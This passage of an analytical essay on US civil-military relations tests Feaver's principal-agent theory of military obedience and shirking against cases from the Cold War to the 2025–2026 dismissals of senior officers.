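| They disagreed, 1969–1989 | 2 | 4 |

For two decades officers usually worked even when they disagreed. After 1968 they shirked in four of six disputes: over North Korea's shooting down of an American spy plane in 1969, the Jordanian civil war in 1970, Nicaragua in 1983, and Lebanon after the bombing of the Marine barracks there the same year. Six disputes is a very small sample, and a different dividing year would change the numbers. Still, the pattern fits poorly with any account in which officers obeyed until the Cold War ended and then stopped. Feaver's theory could accommodate it if the memory of MacArthur's dismissal had faded by then, or if Vietnam had widened the preference gap over limited wars.

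In all six cases the officers were trying to keep the country out of a fight. Tier found that when officers wanted to use force and civilians did not, the officers worked rather than shirked. The reason may be that stalling is harder to detect. An officer can stall a mission with a high estimate that nobody can disprove, but he would have to do something conspicuous to start a war.

Tier also asked whether the country does better when officers get their way. Across 44 cases running to 2016, he counted a success in three of the four disputes that officers won and in 19 of the 22 that civilians won. He also counted all seven cases of shirking (the six above and Haiti in 1994) as successes, which seems to support the "enlightened shirking" that Feaver rejects, but this result depends largely on his scoring rule. He generally counted a decision to stay out as a success if the United States never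 fought there later, or fought there later and lost. The country stayed out in six of the seven cases, and the rule doesn't account for what an intervention might have achieved.

### The Cold War without Huntington's bargain

Feaver found that officers obeyed civilians without being given the autonomy that Huntington's theory predicts. As Owens summarizes the evidence, civilians habitually intruded into military matters during the Cold War, the officer corps became more politicized, and by many of Huntington's own indicators civilians never adopted objective control.

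The institutions changed in the same direction. The first secretary of defense, in 1947, had a tiny staff and little authority over the services. Congress strengthened the office in 1949 and again in 1958, and in the 1960s Robert McNamara used civilian analysts to challenge the services' requests for weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, McNamara went to the Navy's command center to ask how the fleet would stop a Soviet ship. By the usual account, Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, made clear that he considered this the Navy's business. President Kennedy had already rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba, but according to Tier's list, the military still worked rather than shirked. Kennedy did not reappoint Anderson the next year.

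Feaver uses his model to explain the combination. The preference gap was wide, so officers had much to gain by shirking. But monitoring was easy enough for civilians to use it heavily, and officers thought civilians would probably punish any shirking they found. The expected punishment was therefore larger than the gain.

Huntington's forecast that the country would have to become conservative to be secure was even less accurate. *Agency Theory* quotes Feaver's reply that American society almost certainly became more individualistic and more suspicious of the state after 1957. The same decades brought the civil rights movement, a larger welfare system and a great expansion of the individual rights that courts protect. Ronald Reagan's election does not support the forecast, because Huntington meant a conservatism that valued order and the group above the individual, and Reagan campaigned for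 low taxes and individual freedom. The United States outlasted the Soviet Union without becoming conservative in Huntington's sense.

A defender of Huntington could answer that intrusive civilian oversight hurt the country on the battlefield. Many officers believe that civilian meddling lost the Vietnam War. Owens disagrees. He blames bad policy and strategy all around, and points out that Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt interfered with their generals constantly and won. Writing for the Ashbrook Center (2007), an admirer who gives Huntington "two cheers" concedes that his theory does not fit the Cold War. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) suggests that the theory may have matched only a few cases in American military history.

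### What changed in the 1990s

In Feaver's account, civilians continued to monitor the military intrusively in the 1990s, but it began to shirk. He argues that this change occurred because monitoring became easier, the gap between civilian and military preferences widened, and officers came to expect less punishment.

Easier monitoring explains why civilians kept watching closely. By itself, it should have made officers more obedient by raising the chance of catching them shirking, so the other two changes had to outweigh this effect. For example, in the invented border-guard mission, suppose better technology raises the probability of detection under inspection from 0.7 to 0.8, while the probability of punishment falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The army then expects a punishment of 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = 9.6, less than the 10 points it gains by shirking. A wider gap would also raise the gain from shirking.

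The Soviet Union's collapse probably widened the gap by removing an enemy that civilians and officers had in common. Civilians then wanted to use the army for peacekeeping and humanitarian relief, which many officers considered a distraction from preparing for war. The two groups' diverging politics probably widened the gap too. The political scientist Ole Holsti found that the share of senior officers who called themselves Republicans rose from about a third in 1976 to about two-thirds in 1996. But party loyalty only roughly predicts what an officer wants in Haiti or Bosnia. Feaver also thinks the gap was already wide during the Cold War.

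Officers expected less punishment partly because Clinton had weak standing with them and Powell was popular. Owens adds that the president and Congress no longer agreed on security policy.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 also strengthened the military's position relative to civilian leaders. Before then the Joint Chiefs had advised the president as a committee, and because each chief could protect his own service, they often gave only advice that all of them could accept. The act made the chairman alone the principal military adviser and put the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chiefs, under his direction. Congress wanted clearer advice, and it let the other chiefs submit dissenting views. But rivalry among the services had served as a fire alarm for civilians, who would get fewer warnings if one man usually spoke for everyone. A chairman this prominent is also harder to punish,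 particularly if he is as famous as Powell was.

Haiti is perhaps the clearest example of the resulting behavior. A military junta had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. In July 1993 the Clinton administration brokered a deal for his return that would have sent about 600 military engineers under a United Nations flag. According to Tier, officers responded by setting preconditions, and they leaked to the press that the estimate of troops required had risen from 1,500 to 6,000. They relented in August 1994, and American troops landed in overwhelming force the next month. Feaver suggests that the officers may have given way on Haiti in the hope of avoiding intervention in Bosnia.

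Clinton's weakness can't explain everything, though, because Powell's public campaign against intervening in Bosnia began before Clinton was elected. The New York Times reported Powell's objections to limited force on September 28, 1992, and published an article by him on October 8. A longer one appeared in Foreign Affairs that winter, as Weigley (1999) records. The president was still George H. W. Bush, a combat veteran who had just won the Gulf War. Feaver argues that Bush had not settled on a clear policy, so Powell was not openly defying one, though "something short of the idealized relationship prevailed." Another explanation, which follows from the model, is that Bush was about to face an election he seemed likely to lose, and a president with little time left gains little by punishing anyone.

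### Kosovo, step by step

The 1999 Kosovo war contains nearly every element of Feaver's theory, and it also shows how hard the theory can be to apply. Kosovo was a province of Yugoslavia with an ethnic Albanian majority. When an Albanian insurgency grew there, Yugoslav forces began driving Albanians out, and negotiations failed. In Washington, there was a preference gap before the war began, because civilians in the administration mostly favored using force and officers mostly opposed it.

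Clinton chose to bomb, and NATO began on March 24. He limited what he delegated to the military by announcing at the start that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight. This made it easier to win support for the war from Congress and the allies, but it also ruled out the option that many army officers thought decisive.

Civilians then monitored the bombing, examining target lists in such detail that Feaver calls it "an obvious if awkward echo of the Vietnam War." General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces, also had more than one principal to satisfy, and they might disagree about an order. *How to Kill a Military Career*, a conference paper from 2006, says he answered to both NATO's council and the United States, which sat on the council but could also act alone.

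People in the Pentagon resisted the operation by leaking their doubts about it to the press. Clark, by contrast, wanted a bigger war and repeatedly asked to prepare the ground campaign that Clinton had ruled out. Feaver counts these requests as shirking because the president had already decided. Tier counts Clark as working because he made the requests in private, Clinton apparently did not mind them, and Clark complied with the supervision of his air campaign. Both readings are defensible because Clark argued against the decision while carrying it out, and the war's strategy was still open to revision.

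Yugoslavia agreed in June to withdraw its forces, and NATO stopped bombing on June 10. That summer the Pentagon told Clark he would have to give up his command early. *Wesley Clark's War*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article that is scathing about his enthusiasm for ground troops, says he probably lost the job because he pursued an invasion.

If that is right, officers could still be punished in the 1990s. But Clark had little support among the other senior officers, which fits Bessner and Lorber's second condition, and the Pentagon seems to have wanted him gone more than the president did. The leakers were anonymous, which made them much harder to punish. An officer watching this might have concluded that quietly resisting the president's war was safer than pressing him to fight it harder.

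Kosovo is also hard to fit to a model with a single military agent, because the chiefs and the commander in the field wanted opposite things. A researcher who codes the case as shirking has to say whether the military shirked by holding back or by pushing for more. Military leaders were also divided in 1954, when the French were losing at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs favored American air strikes, and the Army's chief of staff strongly opposed them.

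### Desch's threat theory and Kohn's alarm

Desch attributes the trouble of the 1990s to the disappearance of the Soviet threat. In *Civilian Control of the Military*, he argues that a serious foreign threat tends to bring to power civilians who understand defense. It also tends to unite them, turn the army's attention outward, and bring civilian and military ideas closer together. A threat at home does the reverse, so civilian control should be weakest in countries with dangerous internal enemies and no external ones. The United States in the 1990s faced little threat of either kind. Desch predicts only that control in such countries will fall between good and mixed, depending partly on the army's doctrine.

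The prediction is not obvious, because the political scientist Harold Lasswell's reasoning implies that civilian control should have become easier once the Cold War ended. He had feared that a long period of danger would create a "garrison state" in which generals accumulated power.

Desch measures civilian control by who prevails when civilians and officers disagree. He found that civilians had won 59 of 62 disputes between 1938 and the end of the 1980s, but only five of 12 in the 1990s. He also found that control had weakened in Russia, where American explanations such as the Goldwater-Nichols Act and Clinton's presidency do not apply. A cause common to both countries is therefore attractive, though the collapse of the Russian state at the time could also explain the weakening there. Despite the change in the United States, Desch (1998), in *Soldiers, States, and Structures*, declined to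 call the American situation a crisis.

In 1994 Kohn described the American military as "out of control." He returned to the subject after Clinton had left office, in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002). Sulmasy and Yoo quote his conclusion that the military could now "impose its own perspective on many policies and decisions." He saw repeated efforts by officers to frustrate or evade civilian authority when they disliked its direction, but no conspiracy. Sulmasy and Yoo add examples from outside the battlefield, including the Pentagon's successful opposition to Clinton's wish to support a treaty banning land mines.

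Many officers would have disagreed with this description. The National Interest's *Why the Gap Matters* observes that they dealt daily with hostile press stories, badgering by congressional committees and dithering political appointees. This is evidence of close monitoring, but it does not refute Kohn, because a closely monitored military can still get its way.

The three explanations overlap, but their predictions differ, including for the Cold War. Desch's theory predicts that under a high external threat civilians will rely on objective control, and that civilian and military ideas will converge. Feaver finds intrusive monitoring and a wide preference gap in the same period. If Feaver is right about those facts, Desch may still have predicted obedience correctly, but for the wrong reasons. The shirking that Tier lists in 1983 is also a problem for Desch's theory, because that was one of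 the tensest years of the late Cold War.

Desch and Kohn also disagree about the military's unity. Desch expects an army without a clear enemy to become more divided. He reports that Kohn blamed the decade's troubles on growing unity after Goldwater-Nichols. The evidence is mixed, since the chiefs were united against openly gay service but disagreed with their own commander over Kosovo. If unity had been enough to cause the trouble, the trouble should have started soon after 1986. In Tier's list, however, civilians and officers agreed about protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and about invading Panama in 1989. This is weak evidence against Kohn, because even a very powerful chairman has nothing to resist when he agrees with the president.

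The best comparison is probably within the 1990s, when the external threat stayed low. Desch's theory gives little reason to expect control to improve during the decade, while Feaver's allows it to change when a new president or chairman takes office. Tier writes that military opposition to intervention in Bosnia lessened after General John Shalikashvili succeeded Powell in 1993, which favors Feaver's theory. Powell's 1992 articles, published under a president with good standing among officers, fit Desch's somewhat better.

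Desch also argues more broadly that principal-agent theory is more a framework than a theory, and that it ought to predict constant tension because the Constitution always divides authority between Congress and the president. Feaver's model does not predict constant tension, since the preference gap and the chance of punishment can change while the Constitution stays the same, but it does not explain what changes them. A fall in the external threat could plausibly widen the gap, in which case Desch would be describing an earlier step in Feaver's explanation.

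### Who decides what counts as shirking

Feaver judged both the causes and the outcomes in his cases. During some of them he had also worked for the principal, as a member of Clinton's National Security Council staff. That gave him knowledge few scholars have, and there is no reason to doubt his good faith. But a scholar who already knows that officers shirked will easily notice signs that they expected no punishment. If the scholar infers their expectations from their behavior, the theory becomes circular in much the way Feaver said Huntington's was.

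The counts for the 1990s depend heavily on such judgments. Feaver discusses six decisions about force in that decade, and Tier often had to decide for himself whether the military had worked or shirked. Feaver gives examples of shirking before the Gulf War but implies that the military worked overall. He finds relatively little shirking over Somalia. He reports resistance over Bosnia in both 1992 and 1993 without plainly calling either case shirking overall, and he gives no overall verdict on Haiti. He repeatedly describes shirking over Kosovo, but Tier does not count that case as shirking.

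With Tier's codings, the military shirked in only one of the six cases, Haiti. That is about 17 percent, slightly below the 21 percent for the Cold War, so the increase that Feaver set out to explain disappears. If Kosovo and both Bosnia decisions also count as shirking, the figure rises to four in six, or about 67 percent. The trend deserves little weight because it depends on how these three close cases are coded, though Feaver's case for the 1990s also rests on disputes that did not involve force, such as the one over gay service members.

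Even whether the two sides disagreed can be hard to determine. Before the Gulf War, Powell privately preferred to defend Saudi Arabia and give sanctions time to work, but he did not press this on President Bush when he had the chance. In his appendix, Tier follows Feaver and Desch in calling this a disagreement, but his summary table lists it as an agreement.

Owens reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but later in the same article he writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" of the military under Clinton. He may have meant that civilians watched but did nothing about what they saw. If so, he and Feaver agree on the facts, and what Owens calls missing oversight is a low probability of punishment in Feaver's terms. Or the two may have looked at different things, since a White House can examine bombing targets closely while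 leaving the Pentagon's budgets and promotions alone. Civilians needed more inspectors if they were not watching, but more inspectors would have achieved little if they were watching and not punishing.

Desch's measure avoids some of these problems because it is easier to see who won a dispute than whether an officer shirked. The two measures often give different results. In four of the six Cold War cases of shirking, civilians got their way regardless, and over Laos in 1962 officers got theirs without shirking. Desch acknowledges that either side may exaggerate its opening position, that one may persuade the other, and that a compromise may hide a victory. These difficulties can leave the winner in doubt. On Bosnia in 1992, Desch decided that the military had prevailed, but Feaver thought the outcome was unclear.

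Civilians may also choose to defer to the military. Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, distinguish a politician who defers because it is politically useful from one who has lost control. A count of who prevailed would record both as defeated. They note that Congress asks the services every year to list what they want that the president's budget left out, and that civilians defer even when they have their own sources of information.

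An independent test would need at least two coders who separately apply written rules and then publish how often they agreed. One team would code the preference gap, monitoring and expected punishment, using only documents written before the military acted. It would code expected punishment from what officers told one another about the risk. A second team would code obedience without seeing the first team's work or knowing what the theory predicts. Both would treat the chiefs, the services and the field commander as separate agents, and would include ordinary decisions as well as famous disputes. Some of this is impractical, because many of the records are still secret and most qualified coders would already know how Kosovo ended.

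The hardest problem is shirking that nobody noticed. Closer monitoring in the 1990s would have exposed more shirking even if officers had behaved as before, and reporters were eager for stories about Clinton and the generals. Part of the apparent rise in shirking may therefore be due to better detection. To separate more shirking from better detection, coders would need to estimate the probability of detection in each period from something other than the number of cases detected.

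## The US record since 2001

Feaver had largely written *Armed Servants* before September 11, 2001, so he could not have shaped the theory to fit the wars that followed. Those wars are therefore a fairer test than the 1990s, but still an imperfect one, because the entries in the table depend on the same kind of judgments about what officers expected.

| Case | Preference gap | Monitoring | Expected punishment | Prediction | Outcome |
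|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to September 11, 2001 | Narrow | Close | Hardly relevant | Working | Working |
| Iraq invasion plan, 2002–2003 | Wide on troop numbers | Very close | High | Working | Mostly working, with anonymous complaints |
| Treatment of detainees, 2002–2006 | Wide | Fairly light | Low | Shirking | Resistance through Congress and the courts |
| Iraq surge, 2006–2007 | Wide at first | Close | Low | Shirking | Mostly working |
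| Afghanistan review, 2009 | Moderate | Close | Low | Shirking | Leaks and public lobbying |

### When both sides wanted war

In *The Agency of Action* (2013), Bakhtiari, an Air Force major, studied how the United States decided to fight in Afghanistan and then Iraq. She suspected that the military's preference for physical force over other tools, such as information campaigns, was shaping national policy. She divided the policy process into five stages and judged how much informal control civilians and officers had over the decision at each stage. Control should matter most at the start, when officials define the problem and the range of solutions. If officers had more control at that point, the final policy should resemble what they wanted.

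She found that civilians had wanted to use force as much as the officers did. She concluded that agency theory does not help explain behavior when the two sides' preferences barely differ.

This is a limit of the theory more than a failure. The theory predicts that officers will work when they have almost nothing to gain by shirking, and they did. But it would predict the same obedience for any policy both sides liked, so it cannot explain why they liked this one. Bakhtiari's framework has a similar difficulty, because it is hard to tell who controlled a decision that everyone wanted.

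The model does get monitoring wrong. It predicts that civilians who trust the military to share their goals will not monitor it closely, yet Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, monitored it very closely. The likely reason is that civilians and the military agreed about whether to fight, which hid their disagreement about how to fight.

### Rumsfeld, Shinseki and the size of the force

Rumsfeld wanted a lighter military built around new technology, and Sulmasy and Yoo describe stiff resistance to his plans even before the September 11 attacks. In 2002 he canceled the Crusader, a heavy artillery gun that the Army wanted. An official in the Army's congressional liaison office sent lawmakers arguments against the decision and resigned after an investigation. Congress let the cancellation stand. Officers had reason to conclude that Rumsfeld would notice resistance and act on it.

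Rumsfeld pressed for a small, fast force to invade Iraq, while many Army officers wanted one large enough to occupy the country afterward. He repeatedly sent the plan back and examined which units would deploy and when. The model predicts that the military will work rather than shirk under these conditions, and the commanders produced and carried out a plan that used far fewer troops than the existing one.

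Officers mostly complained in ways that were unlikely to be punished. Serving officers criticized Rumsfeld's heavy-handed management to reporters anonymously. In 2006 dozens of retired officers, some recently back from Iraq, publicly called for his resignation. A secretary of defense cannot fire a retired general, and although military law still covers many retired officers, they are almost never prosecuted for criticism. Feaver's model concerns serving officers, but retired officers can voice the views of those still serving, and civilians can't easily tell whether anyone asked them to.

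At a Senate hearing on February 25, 2003, Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, who was still serving as the Army's chief of staff, how many troops the occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki answered several hundred thousand. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told Congress that this estimate was wildly off the mark.

Rumsfeld did not fire Shinseki for this answer, although people often say he did. Shinseki's four-year term ended on schedule that June, and newspapers had named Rumsfeld's choice of successor ten months before the testimony. But a superior's public contradiction was still a penalty, and other generals could see that a similar answer would bring the same treatment.

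The testimony is hard to call shirking. Congress is also the Army's principal, one of its members had asked Shinseki a direct question, and nobody has shown that he disbelieved his own figure. In November 2006 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate that Shinseki had been right about the need for more troops after the invasion. Abizaid's view does not settle what Shinseki believed, but it suggests that Rumsfeld may have lost useful criticism. Close supervision and the public rebuke kept officers working on his plan, but also gave them less reason to tell him what was wrong with it.

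### Lawyers in uniform

Military lawyers resisted the Bush administration more openly than the war planners did. In February 2002 President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda, and that captured Taliban fighters would not count as prisoners of war. Many military lawyers disagreed. According to press reports cited by Sulmasy and Yoo, several privately urged human rights groups and civilian attorneys to sue. Military lawyers defending detainees at Guantánamo Bay met members of Congress and took their clients' cases to federal court.

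Sulmasy and Yoo interpret these moves as attempts to divide the principal by bringing in the courts as well as Congress. They include appeals to customary international law, which they think would make foreign opinion another authority for the president to satisfy. They also list steps the administration could have taken but largely did not: narrowing the lawyers' role, placing them under closer civilian supervision, cutting their numbers, or removing those who resisted. The model predicts shirking when the gap is wide and the risk of punishment is low, and Sulmasy and Yoo believe that is what happened.

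Their case is weakest on the defense lawyers. The Pentagon had assigned these officers to represent detainees, and challenging a court's legality on a client's behalf is part of a defense lawyer's job. One of them, Lieutenant Commander Charles Swift, helped take the case of Salim Hamdan, a former driver for Osama bin Laden, to the Supreme Court. In 2006 the Court ruled that Bush's military courts were unlawful. The Navy passed Swift over for promotion at about the same time, which ended his career there, though nobody has established that the Navy did this to punish him.

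The ruling also weakens the claim that the lawyers "introduced" the courts as another principal. Judges had authority over the question even if no officer brought it to them, and the civilians' right to be wrong does not extend to illegal orders. Sulmasy and Yoo observe that the resistance achieved little, because Congress soon passed a law restoring military tribunals, but Bush had to ask Congress for that law only because he had lost in court. If the press reports are accurate, the private approaches to outside attorneys much more plausibly count as shirking.

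### The surge

By late 2006 Iraq was sliding into civil war, and Bush was considering sending more troops. General George Casey, the commander there, wanted to hand responsibility to Iraqi forces instead, and the Joint Chiefs worried about exhausting the Army. Bush's party had just lost both houses of Congress, which left him in a weak position to punish a general, so the model predicts that the military would drag its feet. Yet in January 2007 Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops, and the military deployed them.

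Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, used the surge decision to test two views of how wartime leaders should treat military advice. "Professional supremacists" think the main danger is civilian mismanagement, so they want to guarantee the military an adequate voice. "Civilian supremacists" think the main danger is a lack of informed civilian direction, so they want civilians to decide even when the military disagrees. Feaver drew on published accounts and anonymous interviews with participants, and concluded that neither view would have worked. If Bush had deferred to the professionals, there would have been no surge, because his key commanders advised against it. If he had simply overruled them, the generals might have revolted and destroyed the surge's political support at home.

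Bush instead tried to reduce the generals' opposition to the surge. He visited the Pentagon to hear the chiefs' objections and addressed their main worry by promising a permanently larger Army and Marine Corps. He also replaced Rumsfeld, Abizaid and Casey. General David Petraeus, who took over in Iraq, believed in the surge. In terms of the model, Bush reduced the officers' gain from shirking and left the expected punishment roughly unchanged.

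Feaver's theory can explain the choice of new commanders, since selection is one of his forms of monitoring, but it explains the promise to the chiefs less well. If civilians have a right to be wrong, a president should not have to offer generals anything to get them to accept a lawful decision. Payne (2023) treats such bargaining as a normal part of the relationship. Payne draws on a case study of the surge and later arguments over Iraq to identify a range of strategies that civilian leaders use to avoid the political penalty for appearing to override the military.

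Disagreement among the officers helped Bush too. Feaver and Kohn point out that some distinguished officers advised him to order the surge and others advised against it. They ask which of these was the "best military advice," a phrase that recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have used for what they provide. When generals disagree, a president can choose both the advice and the adviser. Clinton could not do this because the chiefs were united against letting gay people serve openly.

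Feaver had a stake in this case. Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* notes that he had served on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time of the surge, and that the journalist Tom Ricks attacked the article when it appeared. Richard Betts and Michael Desch each published replies, which *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (Betts, Desch and Feaver 2011) collects with Feaver's response. It is also impossible to know whether the revolt that Bush supposedly avoided would have happened, so he may have conceded more than he needed to.

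Not everyone agrees that the officers worked. Owens's *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq* cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account to argue that the military opposed the surge and then tried to undermine it after Bush had decided. If that is right, the model's prediction was more accurate than the table suggests. But the extra brigades arrived, so any such effort failed to stop the policy.

### Obama and McChrystal

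President Obama's review of the Afghan war in 2009 fits the model better. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, wanted about 40,000 more troops, while Vice President Joe Biden favored a narrower campaign against terrorists. Obama was new to office, had never served in the military and had promised to take the war seriously, so firing his own commander would have hurt him badly politically. In September somebody leaked McChrystal's confidential assessment to Woodward. A few days after it was published, McChrystal told an audience in London that he would not support a strategy like Biden's. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, responded by publicly reminding officials that advice to the president should be private.

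The leak and the speech made it harder for Obama to choose a smaller war. That counts as shirking on a relational goal, although nobody has established who leaked the document. Obama met McChrystal and kept him in command. That December he approved 30,000 more troops and said they would start coming home in July 2011.

McChrystal lost his job the following June over remarks that had much less effect on policy. *Rolling Stone* quoted him and his aides mocking Biden and other officials, and Obama accepted his resignation within days. CNAS's *The Crisis in Civil-Military Relations That Wasn't* (2011) endorses the historian Hew Strachan's judgment that the episode was "a cock-up, not a conspiracy," and notes that McChrystal made no attempt to justify the remarks.

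The contrast makes sense because punishment would have been harder to justify in 2009 than in 2010. In 2009 Obama would have had to prove that a general was lobbying instead of advising, during a debate over troop numbers in which many voters sided with the general. In 2010 the evidence had been published in a magazine. Obama also had Petraeus available as a replacement, much as Truman had had Ridgway. Democracy Arsenal (2012) describes the choice of Petraeus as a sign of how much political pressure Obama was under, since he could replace one famous general only with another. The dismissal did little to narrow the preference gap, because Petraeus supported the same strategy.

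It may have changed what officers expected. In June 2011 Obama ordered a faster withdrawal than his commanders wanted. A commentary carried by KUNC (2011) called the decision extraordinarily risky but within the president's rights. Petraeus told senators that the schedule was more aggressive than he had recommended, and that he would support it. That is close to ideal conduct under Feaver's theory, but Petraeus was speaking at his own confirmation hearing for CIA director, which gave him another reason to be agreeable.

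### Two principals and two parties

Avant's theory, and much of the work that followed it, implies that officers gain freedom when the president and Congress disagree. Harnly's 2024 study tested this on three disputes involving the Air Force: the proposed retirement of the A-10, the creation of the Space Force, and the repeal between 1991 and 1993 of the ban on women flying in combat. In each, she measured the Air Force's autonomy while civilians were deciding by whether its position became policy, and afterward by how much choice it had in carrying the policy out. Her evidence came from hearings, budget submissions, executive orders and policy documents.

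She picked the A-10 and the Space Force because they seemed to contradict the usual expectation, and combat flying because it seemed to fit it. In the first two cases, the Air Force lost the decision even though the president and Congress were divided. The outcome depended partly on whether the two branches shared authority over the question or one of them could settle it alone. Party differences, strong coalitions and effects on particular states also mattered, and could increase or reduce the Air Force's freedom.

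Three cases chosen in this way are enough to refute a rule that division between principals always helps the agent, but they can't show how often it does. For Feaver's model, they show that a second principal may be the stricter one. The military lawyers of 2006 found sympathetic members of Congress and still lost the vote, while the Air Force had White House support over the A-10 and lost to Congress.

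Swain (2014), in *About Face*, proposes that the president's party affects shirking, but is inconsistent about which party makes it likelier. In the abstract, shirking is likelier under Republican presidents, but in the article's conclusion, both monitoring and shirking are likelier under Democrats. The reasoning supports the latter, since Swain describes the officer corps as leaning conservative, which would widen the gap between its preferences and those of a Democratic president.

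There is little evidence for either version. Swain relies on anecdotes, chiefly MacArthur under Truman, Powell under Clinton and McChrystal under Obama, and acknowledges that the article offers no testable hypotheses. There are also cases from Republican administrations. Four of the six Cold War episodes that Tier codes as shirking took place under Nixon or Reagan, and the generals' complaints about Rumsfeld and the lawyers' resistance came under George W. Bush. A fair comparison would divide the number of shirking cases under each party's presidents by the number of disputes, which Swain does not attempt.

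Swain suggests ways to test the idea, such as counting hostile remarks by generals in the press, or comparing how many senior officers resigned or retired under Johnson and Clinton with how many did under Nixon and Reagan. The second measure has a serious flaw, because it doesn't distinguish officers who left in protest from those whom civilians forced out. It would count the departures of 2025 and 2026 as widespread shirking under a Republican president, although civilians forced most of those officers out.

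### The dismissals of 2025 and 2026

On February 21, 2025, a month into his second term, President Trump dismissed General Charles Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth removed several other senior officers the same day, and more followed. *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (ABC News, 2026) counted at least a dozen generals and admirals fired or sidelined by April 2026. *Hegseth fires top Pentagon military planner* (Miller, 2026) put the number of military leaders fired or forced to retire by late October at nearly two dozen.

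*Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) and *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (Scribner, 2026) list the departures and the reasons that officials gave or journalists reported. The table shows the main departures.

| Officer | Post | Departure | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. Charles Brown | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | February 2025 | Hegseth called him "not the right man for the moment" |
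| Adm. Lisa Franchetti | Chief of naval operations | February 2025 | Hegseth had reportedly called her a "DEI hire" |
| Lt. Gens. Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer | Top lawyers of the Army and Air Force | February 2025 | Hegseth had called military lawyers "roadblocks" |
| Vice Adm. Shoshana Chatfield | US representative to NATO's military committee | April 2025 | "Loss of confidence in her ability to lead" |
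| Gen. David Allvin | Air Force chief of staff | Announced August 2025 | Early retirement, which the Pentagon reportedly planned to request |
| Lt. Gen. Joseph McGee | Chief planner, Joint Staff | 2025 | Months of reported clashes with Hegseth |
| Adm. Alvin Holsey | Southern Command | Announced October 2025 | None stated |
| Gen. Randy George | Army chief of staff | April 2026 | None stated; Hegseth reportedly told him to step down |
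| Gen. Christopher Donahue | US Army Europe and Africa | Announced summer 2026 | Hegseth reportedly opposed extending his career |
| Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia | Chief planner, Joint Staff | October 2026 | Accused of leaking classified information |

The accounts of Sylvia's dismissal changed quickly. Early reports either gave no clear reason or cited a lack of confidence. *Top military planner on Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026) then quoted a defense official saying that Sylvia was under investigation for giving information to the press. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reported the more serious accusation that Sylvia had leaked classified information.

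Hegseth also intervened below the top ranks. He blocked or delayed the promotions of 80 or more senior officers, over half of them women or Black, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth's Unmaking of the U.S. Military*. Five former secretaries of defense wrote to Congress to express "deep alarm." In November 2026 the House narrowly rejected a resolution to impeach him over other matters.

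The full scale is uncertain because Hegseth is also shrinking the senior ranks. In a speech that September, he said the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals through firings or cuts to positions (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*). Cook, however, reports that the one-fifth cut is a target for the start of 2027. *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (Myers, 2026) reports that neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say, when asked in December, whether they were meeting the target.

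### Punishment or selection

If the administration removed officers to punish shirking, we would expect those removed to have obstructed it, whatever their private views. If it was selecting for agreement, it would have removed officers it thought disagreed with it, regardless of how they had behaved.

The first dismissals look like selection. President Biden had appointed Brown, Franchetti and General James Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, to their posts, and they had served under Hegseth for only about four weeks, which left very little time to obstruct a policy. Scribner reports that Hegseth had earlier suggested firing Brown for promoting diversity policies. In September 2026, Hegseth said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there, which also concerns what officers believed. When General James Mingus left early as the Army's vice chief of staff,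 Trump chose Hegseth's former senior military assistant to replace him, an officer whose views Hegseth had had ample opportunity to learn.

Sylvia's is the clearest case of punishment, because the alleged leaking, if it happened, was shirking in Feaver's sense. McGee's case is unclear, since reports of clashes do not reveal whether he was obstructing decisions, which would be shirking, or arguing before Hegseth made them, which would be advice. Donahue's case fits neither category well. MacLean (2026), in *Is Pete Hegseth Firing the Wrong General?*, argues that Donahue was taking the blame for the mistakes of Biden's Pentagon. Holsey left a few weeks after his command began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. If he objected to the strikes in private, he was giving the advice his job required.

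Selection is legitimate in Feaver's theory, and Kennedy did much the same when he made Maxwell Taylor chairman. Removing officers for carrying out an earlier president's instructions is harder to reconcile with the theory. An officer who ran a diversity program under Biden was "working" in Feaver's sense, which means doing what civilian leaders wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that officers must now worry that faithfully carrying out today's orders could harm their careers later.

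The border-guard example can be extended to cover this worry. There, the inspected army expected to lose 16.8 points by shirking and stood to gain 10, so it worked. Suppose its officers also see a 0.3 chance that the next administration will impose the same 40-point punishment on them for having obeyed this one, and that shirkers will escape it. Working then carries an expected loss of 12 points, so the army expects to lose only 4.8 points more by shirking than by working. It still gains 10 by shirking, so it shirks. Punishing officers for past obedience can therefore make them less willing to obey if they expect another change of president.

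These dismissals also bear on Bessner and Lorber's second condition, that a president needs military support to punish an officer. Senior officers did not rally to McChrystal in 2010, so Obama's case resembled Truman's. Trump and Hegseth removed Brown and George without any comparable sign that other generals wanted them gone. Military support may be less necessary than the earlier cases implied, at least when the president's party controls Congress and few voters know the general's name. But serving officers say little in public, so some may have approved of the dismissals.

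### What happens to candid advice

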